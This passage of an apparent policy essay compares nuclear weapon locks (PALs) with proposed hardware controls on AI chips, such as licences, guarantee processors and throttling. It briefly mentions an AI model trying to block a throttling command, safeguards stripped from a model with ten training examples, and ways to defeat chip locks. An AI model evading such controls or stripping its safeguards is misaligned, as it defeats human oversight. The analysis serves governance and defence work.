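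Podvig writes that blocking devices similar to PALs came "much later" than the early authorisation codes, but gives no date. They were in place by September 1991, when Bruce Blair and Gennady Pavlov, a Soviet specialist with 30 years' experience of nuclear systems, testified to a Senate subcommittee. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ICBMs Called Secure During Coup* (1991) reports their testimony that all Soviet long-range weapons had electronic locks, while American submarine missiles still had none. The 15,000 smaller Soviet weapons had fewer locks. The Soviet Union had therefore locked more of its long-range missiles than the United States had, although it had reportedly turned down American help. It is unclear whether it got the idea from the Americans.

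The hearing took place a month after a failed coup against President Mikhail Gorbachev, whose nuclear briefcase the plotters had reportedly seized. Pavlov explained that the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff all had to authorise the use of nuclear weapons, except in retaliation. Blair said that the chiefs of the three services that operated the weapons had agreed among themselves to disobey any order from the plotters. He found it "unsettling" that so much depended on the three chiefs.

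A Russian prosecutor, Valentin Stepankov, later interviewed officers about the coup and concluded that the generals and the KGB, the security service, had controlled the nuclear forces all along. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button* quotes him as dismissing "the true value of the 'briefcase'". The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* also describes a General Staff that holds the unlocking codes and can launch without political permission. Podvig, by contrast, writes that the preliminary command needs the national leadership's approval. The accounts may differ because Podvig describes the rules and the others describe what the generals could physically do. A lock stops only people who lack the code, so a foreign country that helps improve it strengthens whoever holds the codes. If the generals hold them, the lock protects the generals from their subordinates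 but does not protect the government from the generals.

### China, Pakistan and Russia

In the early 1990s, Chinese scientists asked Danny Stillman, a Los Alamos employee who visited Chinese nuclear sites, for help with older types of PAL. The United States refused. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, reproduces a New York Times report that the Clinton administration feared teaching China too much about American weapons.

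From 1994, American and Chinese laboratories worked together on guarding and accounting for nuclear materials, which kept the discussion away from the warheads. The two sides did not know each other well. Clyde Layne of the Sandia laboratory recalled that the Chinese scientists had confused PALs with a different technique. The exchanges ended after the Cox Report, published by a committee of the House of Representatives in 1999, accused China of using such contacts to steal weapon designs. Scholars disputed many of the report's claims, but plans for further joint work collapsed.

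Washington debated giving Pakistan lock technology at least twice, the first time right after Pakistan's nuclear tests of 1998. Many government experts were in favour because they thought terrorists had a better chance of getting a bomb there than almost anywhere else. Others pointed to legal restrictions or worried about revealing American designs. The Bush administration instead gave other kinds of security aid, including helicopters, night-vision equipment and training. Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007) puts the cost at almost $100 million over six years. Pakistan was reluctant to reveal critical details of its arsenal, so Americans disagreed about how much the money had helped. American officials believed Pakistan had developed its own version of the PAL.

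Russia received much closer help. Under a December 1994 agreement, American scientists helped Russian colleagues build an automated system that tracked the location and condition of nuclear weapons at several sites. The system connected to the warheads, so the work involved sensitive parts of their design. The Americans again relied on negative guidance.

### Ding's explanation

Harold Agnew, who had proposed the first PALs, thought that any country with nuclear weapons should get help in locking them, "whether it's India or Pakistan or China or Iran". The United States refused to help, which looks perverse because an unauthorised explosion anywhere could start a war. Ding tries to explain the refusal using archives and interviews with participants.

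Earlier scholars had looked for the answer in the giver's motives. Helping a hostile country can hurt a government politically at home. It can also look like approval of that country's bomb, which might encourage others to build one. And a recipient that worries less about accidents may take more risks with its weapons, such as keeping more of them on alert.

Ding argues that the technology also matters. States can share simple methods through a publication or a conversation. Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, said of the early PALs that once you had the concept, "a 12-year-old could comprehend the mechanics within minutes". Explaining how a combination lock on an arming circuit works also reveals very little about the warhead.

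Complex methods depend on tacit knowledge, which engineers gain by practice and find hard to write down. To help design a modern PAL, which is built into the weapon, an engineer needs to know how the parts of the recipient's warhead fit together and draws on experience with their own country's warheads. Each piece of advice can therefore reveal something about either country's weapons. Even negative guidance reveals information, since ten yes-or-no answers could in principle single out one of 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible designs. Ding claims that scientists can give such advice safely only after working together long enough to trust one another and to judge what they can say.

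He tests the argument on four cases:

| Recipient | Years | Technology | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |

The Soviet case suggests that political risk is not a full explanation, because those years included the Berlin and Cuban crises. The contrast between China and Russia is evidence against proliferation risk as the explanation, because both had possessed nuclear weapons for decades and help could hardly have encouraged either to acquire them. However, American scientists had a history of working with the Russians and had done very little work with the Chinese.

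This argument is persuasive, but four cases with a single giver can't fully separate the explanations. Pakistan fits all of them, because it had only just tested a bomb, the law was an obstacle, and the technology was complex. The Chinese request is harder for Ding to explain, because the scientists asked for older PALs, which should have been easy to share. Politics explains that refusal better. The Chinese government had crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, and an American laboratory official recalled strong opposition within the government to any collaboration with China.

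Trust also depended partly on politics, because the American and Russian scientists got to know each other through exchanges that both governments allowed and paid for. The complexity of a technology probably determines how much trust scientists need, but they can build that trust only if their governments give them the chance.

### What each side could lose

A country that shares lock technology understandably fears exposing its secrets. Details of a lock's defences would be more useful to a terrorist group that had stolen an American weapon and could not make its own than to a rival nuclear power, which already knows how to build a bomb. A secret given to a friendly laboratory might still reach such a group later.

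The country receiving help also has to reveal information. A Chinese institute declined a joint experiment on detecting nuclear tests because the measurements might have let the Americans work out the size of past Chinese explosions. The Pakistanis, for their part, suspected that American technology in their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let Washington turn the weapons off, according to Arms Control Wonk.

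When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile was on Ukrainian territory, but Moscow controlled the electronic locks and the command system. Ukraine could not fire the weapons, and in 1994 it agreed to give them up. This is the closest a PAL has come to giving one country a veto over weapons in another's possession. But Ukraine inherited the arrangement rather than negotiating it, so its case is poor evidence that a government would accept such an arrangement.

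Openness can reduce the fear of a hidden weakness. In 1997 the American standards agency, NIST, needed a new encryption method, but many cryptographers suspected that the National Security Agency influenced its work. NIST therefore held a public competition in which anyone could submit a design and experts around the world could try to break it. The winner, the Advanced Encryption Standard, now protects most of the world's financial transactions. The weapons laboratories could not publish a warhead lock this way without helping thieves. A lock for AI chips might be easier to publish if its security depended on secret keys rather than a secret design.

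### Shared assurance technology for AI

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, want rivals to use a published design of this kind. They start from what they call the assurance dilemma, in which the United States and China might each prefer to slow down if the other did, but neither can be sure the other would keep its word. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance about a pause, he likewise replied that China might not take one.

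They propose building a secure processor into AI hardware. It would monitor the data going to and from the chip and block any computation that broke the agreed rules, such as a training run above a size limit. Because the checks would happen on the chip, a developer would not have to send details of its work to a rival. The parties could change the rules through software updates, but only if enough of them approved. Both countries could study the design to check that it contained no kill switch. They would also need to inspect finished chips, since a factory could depart from the design.

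The published design resembles the help with PALs, because each country would get a better tool for controlling its own systems. Giving other countries a say over the rules goes much further. If nine governments belonged to the scheme and any five could change a rule, China's data centres could end up running under a limit that China had voted against. If every change needed both American and Chinese consent, neither could impose a rule on the other, but either could block an urgent correction. Washington never had this sort of power over Soviet or Russian weapons, so the PAL exchanges are no evidence that rivals would agree to it.

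Rivals could also help each other without any veto. For example, an American laboratory might share a method for protecting AI models from theft, which a Chinese developer would have its own reasons to use. The old worry that safeguards encourage bolder behaviour would still apply. American commanders came to like PALs partly because the locks let them disperse weapons more widely, and a government that trusts its controls over an AI system may use it in riskier ways.

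### The objection that China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject agreements with China altogether. They argue that American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own developers ignored it. They add that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain from any rule that slowed the leader. They also argue that inspectors could not catch the cheating, because the same model can switch from writing a legal brief to writing a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory".

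As evidence, they point out that other governments knew Germany was violating the Versailles Treaty after the First World War but lacked the will to stop it, and that the Soviet Union had a very poor record of keeping arms control agreements. They would rather have the United States and its allies deny China advanced chips, software and cloud access for as long as those countries control the supply.

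The German example is a serious problem for anyone relying on verification, because detecting a violation achieves little if nobody acts on it. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse partly answer this by proposing a processor that would block a forbidden computation instead of only reporting it. But it could block computations only on chips that contained it. A government determined to cheat could use its own unlocked chips, which the other parties would then have to find.

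If governments can't track chips well enough to enforce a treaty, they will also struggle to keep them out of China. Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite a Singapore case in which prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted chips, and a review that found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking such chips through cloud services. Denial can tolerate more leakage than a treaty, however, because a smuggled chip reduces the American lead slightly, whereas a treaty that only one side obeys could give the other side the lead.

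The objection that a country might cheat is much weaker when the help is with locks such as PALs. A country that accepts advice on locking its weapons and then leaves them unlocked has not broken any limit, and it endangers itself as well as its rivals. It might still neglect the locks, as the Strategic Air Command did when it set its codes to eight zeros, but it would gain no advantage over the country that helped.

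Another of their examples does apply to technical help. Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which began with a speech in 1953, gave countries nuclear technology and training for civilian use, and some of it ended up in weapons programmes. Methods for controlling an AI model may also make it more useful. Before sharing such a method, a government would have to ask what else the recipient could do with it, much as American officials did when China asked for old locks.

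## Proposed locks on AI chips compared with the nuclear designs

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues proposed requiring several parties to approve any very large AI training run, and cited PALs as a precedent for multiparty control. Each party would use its own secret key to cryptographically sign the runs it approved. The AI chips would check the signatures and process nothing if one was missing. The parties might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body.

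The precedent doesn't fit well, because a PAL checks a code and can't detect how many people supplied it. The secret-sharing backup that interested American planners in the late 1970s is a closer match, because it mathematically required a certain combination of officials to produce a code. But those officials all served one government, and anyone who saw the code could reuse it until somebody changed it, whereas a set of signatures would approve only one particular training run.

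Sastry and colleagues point out that a party can't judge a run without knowing something about it, and the details may be trade secrets. They suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a developer prove a statement about a run, such as its size, without revealing anything more. They also warn that anyone with a veto could block useful research as easily as dangerous research. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no prototype of multiparty control and no settled answer on who would manage the keys, how to choose the signatories or what to do when one of them does not reply.

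### Operating licences

An operating licence controls whether a chip can keep running, whatever job it is doing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes how one would work:

1. The regulator or manufacturer writes a licence for a certain amount of work and signs it with a private key.
2. The chip checks the signature with the matching public key, which sits in memory that the owner cannot change.
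3. The chip also checks the licence's serial number and the device number on it, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence or copy one to another chip.
4. A meter counts the work, for example in clock cycles, energy or data sent to memory.
5. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new licence.

A public key can confirm a signature but cannot produce one, so an owner who read the key out of the chip would gain nothing.

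Intel's On Demand scheme already uses a similar lock, with customers buying licences to unlock features built into their processors. A RAND proposal that Ansari describes would cut a chip to 1 percent of its performance when the licence expired. But an AI developer whom a government has refused a licence has a much stronger motive to defeat the lock than an Intel customer, who could buy the feature from Intel.

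*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes the most elaborate version, which would put the licence check in thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block generates a random number and sends it out. The authority signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature and adds to its allowance. Each new request carries a new random number, so an old licence cannot be reused. Every operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops performing some small but essential task, such as routing data left or right inside the chip. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power.

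The blocks would take up little space. Each would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need about 400 million, or about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100.

Issuing the licences would be a bigger job than releasing PAL codes. The paper estimates that a million chips would use about 36 trillion licences in five years, at two per block per day, or roughly 230,000 every second. (Its footnote lists 1,000 blocks per chip, but the total fits 10,000.) American headquarters would release PAL codes only in a grave crisis, with senior people paying attention. Officials could not review licences at that rate, so software would have to sign them, and an attacker who took over that software could issue licences without tampering with any chips.

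### The guarantee processor

A licence shows that somebody approved the use of a chip, but not what the chip is computing. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is an attempt to check the computation too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes putting each AI chip, or small group of chips, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions to and from the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could encrypt them, sign them and keep records.

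Suppose three chips contribute 2, 3 and 4 × 10²⁰ operations to training a model. Their guarantee processors attach signed receipts to the intermediate results, and the next processor adds up the operations to get 9 × 10²⁰. It can then certify to a regulator that the model took less than 10²¹ operations, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. A developer could also show that it had not trained a large model in secret by accounting for all its jobs and proving that they used the data centre's whole capacity.

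The lock could also enforce rules, like the shared processor that Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose. It might have to install an update about every three months, and would stop the AI chip if it did not. The power to approve new rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

The enclosure must be stronger if it is meant to guarantee a chip's future work than if it is meant only to help check past work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) says a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for checking past work, because a cheat who fears exposure will not break a seal that inspectors examine. For a guarantee about future work, the enclosure would have to disable the chip before anyone could get past the lock, because a government that had decided to leave an agreement would not care who saw the broken seal.

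The original plan was for chips to enforce the rules on their own, so that no authority needed to know where they were or what they were doing. Early versions under the 2025 proposal would not be fully self-enforcing, because some rules are too vague for a chip to check and nobody would trust an untested enclosure without occasional inspections. Inspectors would need a list of who has the chips and where they are, so chip owners would lose some privacy.

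### Slowing the chip instead of stopping it

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes a control with several settings between full speed and off. The control would restrict the chip's memory system, because a chip waiting for data cannot calculate, however fast its arithmetic is.

They and two colleagues at Princeton simulated an Nvidia A100 running parts of large language models. They tested prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt, and decode, the stage in which it produces the answer piece by piece. The most effective controls acted on the L2 cache, a store of data that the whole chip shares.

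| Restriction | Loss of speed in prefill | Loss of speed in decode |
|---|---|---|
| Cache cut to one-eighth of its size | 80% | 3% |
| Cache eight times slower to respond | 3% | 80% |
| Cache sends data at one-eighth of the rate | 66% | 19% |

Someone who wanted to slow the whole job would therefore need to use more than one control. Each would add about 10,000 one-bit storage elements at most, which is negligible on a chip of this size. Prefill settled at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles. Even 80,000 cycles is less than a ten-thousandth of a second at the A100's clock speed. (The paper gives about 50 milliseconds, apparently a slip.)

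Slowing an AI system down would suit an operator who suspects that it is misbehaving but isn't sure. The operator gets time to investigate, and other work on the chip can continue. The PAL has no equivalent, because a partly armed warhead has no use.

Throttling is a much weaker lock against the chip's owner. An 80 percent loss of speed means a job takes five times as long, or needs five times as many chips. RAND's fallback to 1 percent would mean a hundred times as many. Ma and Forzani also assume that nobody can alter the hardware on the chip, whereas Sandia's engineers spent years trying to make a bomb's hardware impossible to alter. The assumption is reasonable for the opponent Ma and Forzani mainly have in mind, an AI model that can reach only software. They did not simulate training, and they leave others to work out how to detect a dangerous system.

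### What exists and what doesn't

Ansari sorted 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they were to use in April 2026. Those ready for use included cloud companies' billing records, rough monitoring of electricity consumption, inspections and export controls, none of which is a lock. Embedded off-switches, guarantee processors and operating licences strong enough to resist a government still needed research and development. Ansari put multiparty control in the lowest category, "speculative". The throttling controls, which appeared a few months later, exist only in simulation.

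Chips already on sale have many of the parts a lock would need. The H100 has secret keys fused into it at the factory, runs only firmware with a valid signature, and can prove to a distant computer which firmware it is running. It also has counters for its operations and data transfers, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and firmware can access them. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) estimated that leading firms could close the gaps and make the hardware secure enough in 18 months to four years. According to Ansari, it allowed another four years for the chips to spread widely.

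Firms designed these features mostly to protect a chip's owner or its tenants from outsiders. A lock on an AI chip would have to work against the owner, who has physical access to the chip and can spend as long as he likes attacking it. One hardware expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) said that security researchers had broken every hardware security module, a device built to guard cryptographic keys, that they had got hold of. That is one person's recollection, but it is a good reason to wait for independent attacks on a finished chip before trusting any estimate of its strength. Sandia learned the same lesson from the engineer who picked its coded switch after the National Security Agency had failed to.

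### The PAL's features on a chip

Later PALs had six features that bear on these designs.

| PAL feature | Licence blocks across the chip | Guarantee processor | Throttling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep placement | Thousands of blocks among the working circuits | One processor, in an enclosure with the AI chip | Controls inside the memory system |
| Tamper response | Blocks could cancel their allowance | Wipes keys and can blow fuses | None; assumes unaltered hardware |
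| Limited tries | Not needed with signatures | Not needed with signatures | Depends on how the chip authenticates the command |
| Rekeying | Public key fixed in the circuit | Approved updates can change the rules and who sets them | Depends on the same command system |
| Group codes | Different keys for different batches | Different rules for different devices | Several levels of slowdown |
| Training codes | Renewals are routine, refusals are not | Updates are routine, refusals are not | A mild setting could serve as a drill |

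Deep placement is where the licence blocks most resemble a late PAL. Sandia buried its lock so that an intruder would have to dismantle the weapon to reach it. The off-switch design puts the lock's transistors right beside the circuits they control, so that cutting out one is likely to damage the other. Suppose that an attacker can remove a block cleanly 999 times in 1,000, and that a single mistake ruins the chip. The chance of removing all 10,000 is

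0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045, or about 1 in 22,000.

As with the two strong links in a warhead, this works only if the failures are independent. If the circuit that checks signatures has a flaw, all 10,000 copies have it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* therefore recommends mixing several designs, including one that uses no cryptography.

A lock spread through the whole chip is also hard for outsiders to audit, and a rival government will not accept a lock that it cannot inspect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds the commercial objection that a manufacturer may have to delay or redesign the entire chip to improve a lock inside it. The paper considers putting the verification hardware outside the chip instead. Some AI researchers therefore have good reasons to move their locks outwards, even though the nuclear laboratories moved theirs inwards for security.

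Tamper response is harder on a chip than it was in a bomb. Suggestions include a fine electrical mesh around the chip, radio waves that detect a change in the enclosure's shape, and a thin layer of explosive particles to destroy the circuits. But an AI chip consumes hundreds of watts, and the enclosure has to let the heat out without giving an attacker a way in. Much of the existing research concerns smart cards and other devices that produce little heat. The sensors also need power, even while the chip is being shipped. Deriving the chip's key from tiny irregularities in the enclosure would avoid the need for a battery, because cutting the enclosure open would destroy the key.

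False alarms would be a nuisance too. If each chip's enclosure averaged one false alarm every hundred years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. If alarms triggered the fuses, each false alarm would destroy a working chip.

A PAL needs a limit on tries because its code is short enough to guess, whereas guessing a digital signature is infeasible. Among the chip locks, only the licence block without cryptography is vulnerable to guessing. It shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority and accepts a licence only if it contains the right 50. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper might know half of the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50, which could take 2²⁵, or 34 million, attempts. The design therefore imposes a delay of one second per attempt, which stretches the attack to about a year. Unlike a lockout after too many tries,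 a delay can't be used by a saboteur to disable the chip.

Licences have a clear advantage over PAL codes because they expire. Relocking American missiles after a limited strike would mean delivering new codes to them, whereas a chip locks itself again when its allowance runs out. But if somebody steals the authority's private key, nobody can give the chips a new public key, because the blocks' wiring is fixed. The proposed remedies are to split control of the private key among several parties and to use different keys for different batches. With a million chips in 100 batches, one stolen key would unlock 10,000 chips. The design's stated goal is to stop the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more, so the batches would need to be smaller.

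Training codes let a crew rehearse without arming the weapon. A chip's licence is renewed often but rarely refused, so routine use hardly tests how the lock responds to a refusal. An authority that never refuses a licence cannot be sure the lock works, much as McNamara could not tell from Washington that the Minuteman lock did nothing. The authority could test the lock by occasionally withholding licences from a few chips, with the owner's agreement.

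### Bombs wait and chips work

A bomb may sit in a bunker for decades, and its lock has to open for use at most once. An AI chip runs day and night, so even a small burden from its lock adds up. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would typically tolerate an extra cost of 1 to 2 percent, rising to 5 percent if regulations required it and 20 percent with strong support from the top. For a $10 billion data centre, those figures come to $100–200 million, $500 million and $2 billion. The guarantee processor could also slow the traffic between chips, but Ansari found no published estimate of how much.

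One benefit of constant use is that chips go out of date quickly, so manufacturers can fix a weak lock in the next generation and attackers must start again. American forces in Europe replaced their early locks far more slowly.

Someone who wants to train a frontier model needs thousands of working chips, whereas Anderson's hypothetical bomb thief needs only one working weapon and could ruin several to get it. Suppose that unlocking a device takes a laboratory one week and costs $10,000. That would be catastrophic for a warhead, but unlocking 10,000 chips would cost $100 million and take ten laboratories about 19 years. Vulnerability to a slow physical attack might therefore be tolerable in a chip lock, though not in a PAL. The danger for chips is an attack that takes almost no time or money to repeat, such as one that uses a stolen signing key or a flaw in the firmware.

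The large number of chips also helps inspectors, who can destroy a few hundred to check the rest. If 1 percent of a shipment had been altered, a random sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95 percent of the time. The inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration among billions of transistors. And they would need access to the shipment, whereas American soldiers stayed with the nuclear warheads. Several proposals add location verification because brokers resell AI chips and smugglers move them across borders.

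### Deciding what to block

A PAL blocks one act, arming the weapon without the code, whatever the crew's reasons. AI chips do much the same arithmetic for a weather forecast, a medical model and a cyberweapon, so a lock meant to block only the cyberweapon would have to distinguish it from the other uses.

An operating licence avoids the problem by leaving the judgement to whoever issues it. Software that tries to recognise AI training automatically can do well in tests and still raise mostly false alarms if few jobs are AI training. Ansari cites a classifier that was 95 percent accurate on cloud computers whose users were not trying to fool it. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were AI training, and the classifier were right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of job, it would catch 95 of the training jobs and wrongly flag 495 others, so about five in every six alarms would be false. The 95 training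 jobs may also be legal, because the classifier does not distinguish permitted training from forbidden training.

The guarantee processor can do better because it has access to the data and can count operations precisely, but it still can't detect the user's intentions. If a model searches a program for security holes, the calculation is the same whether the user means to repair them or exploit them.

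A limit on the size of training runs also misses dangerous changes that take very little compute. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. A chip lock that didn't interfere with ordinary work would not detect a job that small. A developer can also transfer abilities from a large model to a smaller one, or split a run between sites. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, according to Ansari, which weakens the case for locks that limit how many chips can work together.

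### Chips already in use

Kennedy could order locks for every American warhead in NATO because his government owned them all, whereas nobody owns all the AI chips. The chips already sold have no lock that works against their owners. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add a guarantee processor to the leading designs, and that older chips would become useless for frontier work 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. If manufacturers had started when the estimate appeared in April 2025, locked chips would have replaced older ones in frontier work between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Factories still make chips without locks, and a state with its own factories could resume making them at any time.

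Retrofitting would be faster. A firmware update could make some existing chips require a licence, but the manufacturer would have to sign it and the owner would have to install it. A skilled attacker can sometimes defeat such firmware by briefly changing the voltage while the chip checks the signature. Another option is to replace the card that connects the chip to the network with one that acts as the guarantee processor. An outside company could make the card, but an owner could remove it more easily than a lock inside the chip.

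### How close does the comparison have to be?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such comparisons say that AI is a general-purpose technology, is largely in private hands, and changes too fast for nuclear rules to fit. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Nuclear history provides a vocabulary for strategic problems and a record of policies that failed. It also makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because governments once took similar ones seriously.

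That defence covers how Sastry and colleagues used PALs. They wanted to show that requiring several approvals for a dangerous act is not an outlandish idea, and the differences between a chip and a bomb hardly matter for that purpose. The defence would not cover a claim that chip locks will resist attack because PALs did. That claim depends on the engineering, which differs in most important respects, and outsiders have never been able to test how strong PALs are.

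The choice of nuclear comparison also affects which policy seems natural. *Superintelligence Strategy* likens AI chips to enriched uranium, which suggests keeping them away from dangerous people, while a comparison with the PAL suggests letting people have the chips and controlling what they can do with them. Hatz notes two weaknesses in the uranium comparison that Sastry and colleagues had pointed out themselves. Chips give off no detectable radiation, and once a developer releases a trained model, others can copy it without limit. The copying is equally a problem for locks, because the copies can run on chips without them.

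Defenders of chip locks respond to these difficulties by arguing that a lock does not have to be unbreakable. Sastry and colleagues hope only that getting round one will be difficult and expensive. Gomes wants hardware controls to be one layer of defence alongside software safeguards, institutions and legal liability, because no single layer can deal with every threat. Ansari thinks the right standard is tamper evidence, as in international nuclear inspections, rather than perfect tamper resistance.

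This is convincing for smugglers and for companies that want to stay out of court. They need thousands of chips, so even a modest cost per chip may deter them. It is less convincing for a government that can spend billions looking for a method it can repeat cheaply. Sandia's first combination lock offered a few hours' delay, which was useful because American soldiers might retake the weapon in that time. Delay on a chip is likewise useful only if somebody can act before the attacker gets through, and tamper evidence is useful only if an inspector is allowed to examine the chip.

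## What an AI chip lock should do when permission fails to arrive

A lock on an AI chip can fail by letting a forbidden training run proceed or by stopping work that the rules allow. Guarding against one failure usually makes the other more likely, as with nuclear weapons. Choosing which failure to risk is hardest when the lock receives no answer, because the cause might be a refusal or only a broken cable.

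### Two meanings of "always"

For a nuclear weapon, "always" meant being ready to fire on a valid order. No such order ever reached the locked weapons, so a lock that would have jammed did no visible harm. Hospitals, companies and armed forces use AI chips all day, so a lock that shuts by mistake harms them immediately.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that switching off a dangerous system works only if people can spot the danger in time, reach the right components and interrupt them "without creating an even greater hazard". Shutting down a data centre that runs hospital records beside a suspect AI model fails the last condition. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists unplugging a whole data centre as an emergency measure, so it advises keeping important non-AI computing elsewhere. Operators could also unplug only the AI servers,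 and inspectors or cameras could confirm this.

Under an agreement to restrain AI, the stop command must also "always" work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an "Off Switch" that would let a legitimate authority halt dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, perhaps for decades. People who want such a switch need locks that reliably shut on command, but a hospital that depends on the same kind of equipment needs them to stay open.

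### Fail-closed licences

An unwilling owner can block a regulator's stop signal to the chips because the owner controls every cable into the building. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore concludes that the only reliable remote off switch is a licence that the authority can decline to renew. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* uses a fail-closed design, or "deadman's switch", for the same reason.

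With this design, a refusal, a cut cable and a lost key all stop the chip. In a war, an enemy could disable a country's AI chips by cutting them off from the licensing authority until their licences expired. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the authority's signing key would disable the chips permanently. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places, although each backup is another target for thieves. It also recommends licences that last for days, so that engineers have time to restore a broken connection, send the licence data by satellite or carry it on a storage device.

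Petrie (2024) worked out the details of a firmware version in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, or nearly seven days' work at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Ideally, a chip would store several licences so that it could start the next one without contacting anyone.

The chip has to record each licence it has used, and its secure memory may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If 100 bits had to last five years and each licence used up one, a licence would have to cover about 18 days. That is convenient for a hospital, but a regulator who discovered something alarming might have to wait 18 days for the chips to stop, or longer if the chips held spare licences.

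Power cuts are another problem. In Petrie's design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence, but it can restart with a stored one. The main off-switch design does not allow stored licences, because each licence is tied to a new random number. If a storm cut off both the electricity and the network, its chips would stay locked after the power came back, until someone restored contact with the authority.

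### Fail-open designs

A fail-open lock lets the chip run when permission is missing, so a hostile owner can defeat it by blocking the authority's messages. The throttling controls that Ma and Forzani simulated have this weakness if they depend on a command from outside. Ma and Forzani acknowledge that an AI model or a hostile person might try to block the command. They also consider putting a detector on the chip, but that would require a much better understanding of what goes on inside AI models.

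*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the nearest published proposal to a deliberate fail-open design, an agreement based only on verification. The chips would keep trustworthy records of their work but would never stop working. A state that failed to produce its records would face retaliation, probably including the other states' withdrawal from the agreement. No hospital would lose service because of a missed message, but a state could hide a forbidden run by claiming that some of its chips had gone missing.

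A fail-open agreement may nevertheless be the more stable kind. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* models two rival states that are deciding whether to keep an agreement or break it and race. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If winning is worth *W*, the chance of a catastrophe during the race is *p*, and the first state to cheat wins with probability *q* if there is no catastrophe, then cheating does not pay as long as

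*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* < 1.

With *W* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.1, the agreement holds if *q* is below 0.74. If winning is worth 2, *q* must be below 0.56, so the result depends heavily on how much each government wants to win.

The lock matters because it changes *q*. If one state secretly finds a way round a fail-closed lock, its rivals' chips are still locked, so it can build up a long lead before the rivals unlock theirs. Under verification alone, the rivals can start racing as soon as they detect the cheating, which keeps *q* closer to one half. But verification alone would also leave every state with large numbers of unrestricted chips, ready for a very fast and dangerous race. The argument also assumes that governments would act on a violation, which is far from certain.

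### Slowing down after a missed renewal

RAND's proposal to cut an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its speed is a compromise between shutting it down and letting it run normally. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) allow for either shutting down or severely slowing a chip that has used up its licensed work. They call their scheme a "Compute Pause Button" because governments could pause AI development by refusing to renew licenses.

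A uniform slowdown affects small users most. A hospital with eight chips would be left with less than a tenth of one chip's output, which is effectively nothing. The owner of a million chips would still have the equivalent of 10,000, although coordinating so many slow chips would waste some of that capacity.

A lock could also slow the chip in stages, perhaps using Ma and Forzani's controls. Suppose that after a missed renewal a chip ran at full speed for one week, at half speed for the next and at a quarter speed for two more, and then stopped. An honest owner would have four weeks to fix the fault. A cheat would get

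7 + 3.5 + 3.5 = 14 days

of full-speed work. A training run of 10²⁵ operations takes 10,000 chips about 29 days, so they would get almost halfway. With 25,000 chips, the cheat could finish. A grace period therefore has to be short compared with the run it is meant to prevent, and a regulator might reasonably give a hospital a longer one than a frontier developer.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes that when a chip's licence lapses, the lock should limit what the chip may do instead of how fast it works. The chip would fall back on a "baseline ruleset", which the proposal likens to a bill of rights. It could still run anything as part of a small cluster with a slow outside connection. It could also run particular jobs that the authorities had permanently approved, such as a well-tested model or a common simulation. A hospital could then keep using its diagnostic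 software during a dispute that had stopped frontier training.

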